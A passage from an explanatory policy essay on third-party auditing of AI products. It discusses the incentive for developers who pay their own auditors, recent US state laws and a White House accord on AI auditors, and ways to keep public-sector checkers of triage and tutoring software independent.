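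The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same objection and argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudged a product would have to pay the claims itself. This should work best where the harm is obvious and a lawyer can trace it to the software. It would work badly if someone died after following a chatbot's advice to stay at home and nobody read the conversation. It would hardly work at all if a class learned less algebra than it should have.

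American states have begun to pass laws on licensed checkers, which the bills call *independent verification organisations*:

- **California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for approving such organisations. The other, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) covers both).
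- **Illinois.** A law signed in July requires the largest developers of advanced models to have an independent audit every year.
- **Connecticut.** The state will run a pilot with up to five approved organisations. Their certificate would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
- **Virginia.** A state commission is studying how to license such organisations.

In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed checkers.

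California's law covers any AI system or model, so an organisation approved under it could assess a tutor or a symptom checker, but nobody has to hire one. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a checker take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule prevents a bonus for passing, but it doesn't affect R, because the company can pay in full for an unfavourable report and hire somebody else next year.

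An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case. This is better, because developers would have gained more from a false pass if it had given them legal protection. Legislators also removed a plan for the state to write minimum safety standards, a change that BSA, a software trade association, welcomed. California will therefore have government-approved checkers but no government targets, which leaves out the half of Hadfield and Clark's scheme meant to keep the checkers accountable.

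### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord that also relies on outside auditors. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

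The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. The commitments are voluntary, although Trump called the accord morally binding, and each company hires its own auditor, so R is no smaller than before.

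The accord will do very little directly for patients and pupils. The risks it names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. It doesn't mention health advice or children. An auditor could confirm that every control on a model works without testing its answers to health questions, such as those about asthma.

The accord does cover the base models beneath many of these products, including Khanmigo and ChatGPT Health. If an auditor found that a company can't tell when its model's behaviour has changed, that would matter to every hospital using the model. But the hospitals might never hear of it, because under the accord the auditor reports to the company's own board committee. The accord doesn't cover the applications that other firms build on these models, or the schools and clinics that run them.

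### When the builder is a public body

The incentive condition still applies to a public builder that isn't trying to win customers, but R takes another form. Suppose a state checking agency has a budget of £10 million, set each year by the ministry whose triage software it tests. If a damning report carried a one in five chance of losing a tenth of that budget, the expected loss would be £200,000, the same R as the private laboratory's. The agency's director can work this out without anyone making a threat.

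Random assignment from a list of private firms doesn't fully solve this if the ministry also writes the list. A levy has the same problem if the ministry controls the fund. California's law requires a checker to have no operational or management dependence on the party it assesses or that party's affiliates. It's unclear whether the MHRA would pass that test as a checker of NHS England, since both answer to the same ministers. The law's definition of an auditor doesn't settle the matter, because it covers people, companies, universities and non-profits but doesn't mention government agencies.

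One remedy is to hand over the money in advance. The Education Endowment Foundation, which paid for NFER's evaluation of Aila, began with a large grant from the same department that set up Oak. Since the foundation already holds the money, a minister who dislikes a result can't easily take it back. Parliament could fund a medical checker in the same way, or set its budget for five years at a time and have it report to a committee instead of a minister.

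The penalty is harder to arrange for a public builder. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, but a ministry is unlikely to close its own triage line, and callers would suffer if it did. A public builder therefore needs a check before launch, when stopping is least disruptive, and a legal duty to publish the result whatever it is. South Korea's state auditors were independent enough to criticise the AI textbooks severely, but they did so after the government had spent the money.

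Health services in different countries could also check one another. Germany, Sweden, Britain and Australia all run public telephone lines that use triage software, and none depends on another's ministers for its budget. Two countries that checked each other would each have a reason to be lenient, so the four could assign checkers by lot, with a rule against such pairs. Each checker would need clinicians who know the other country's language and guidelines, which would make the test slower and more expensive than a domestic one.
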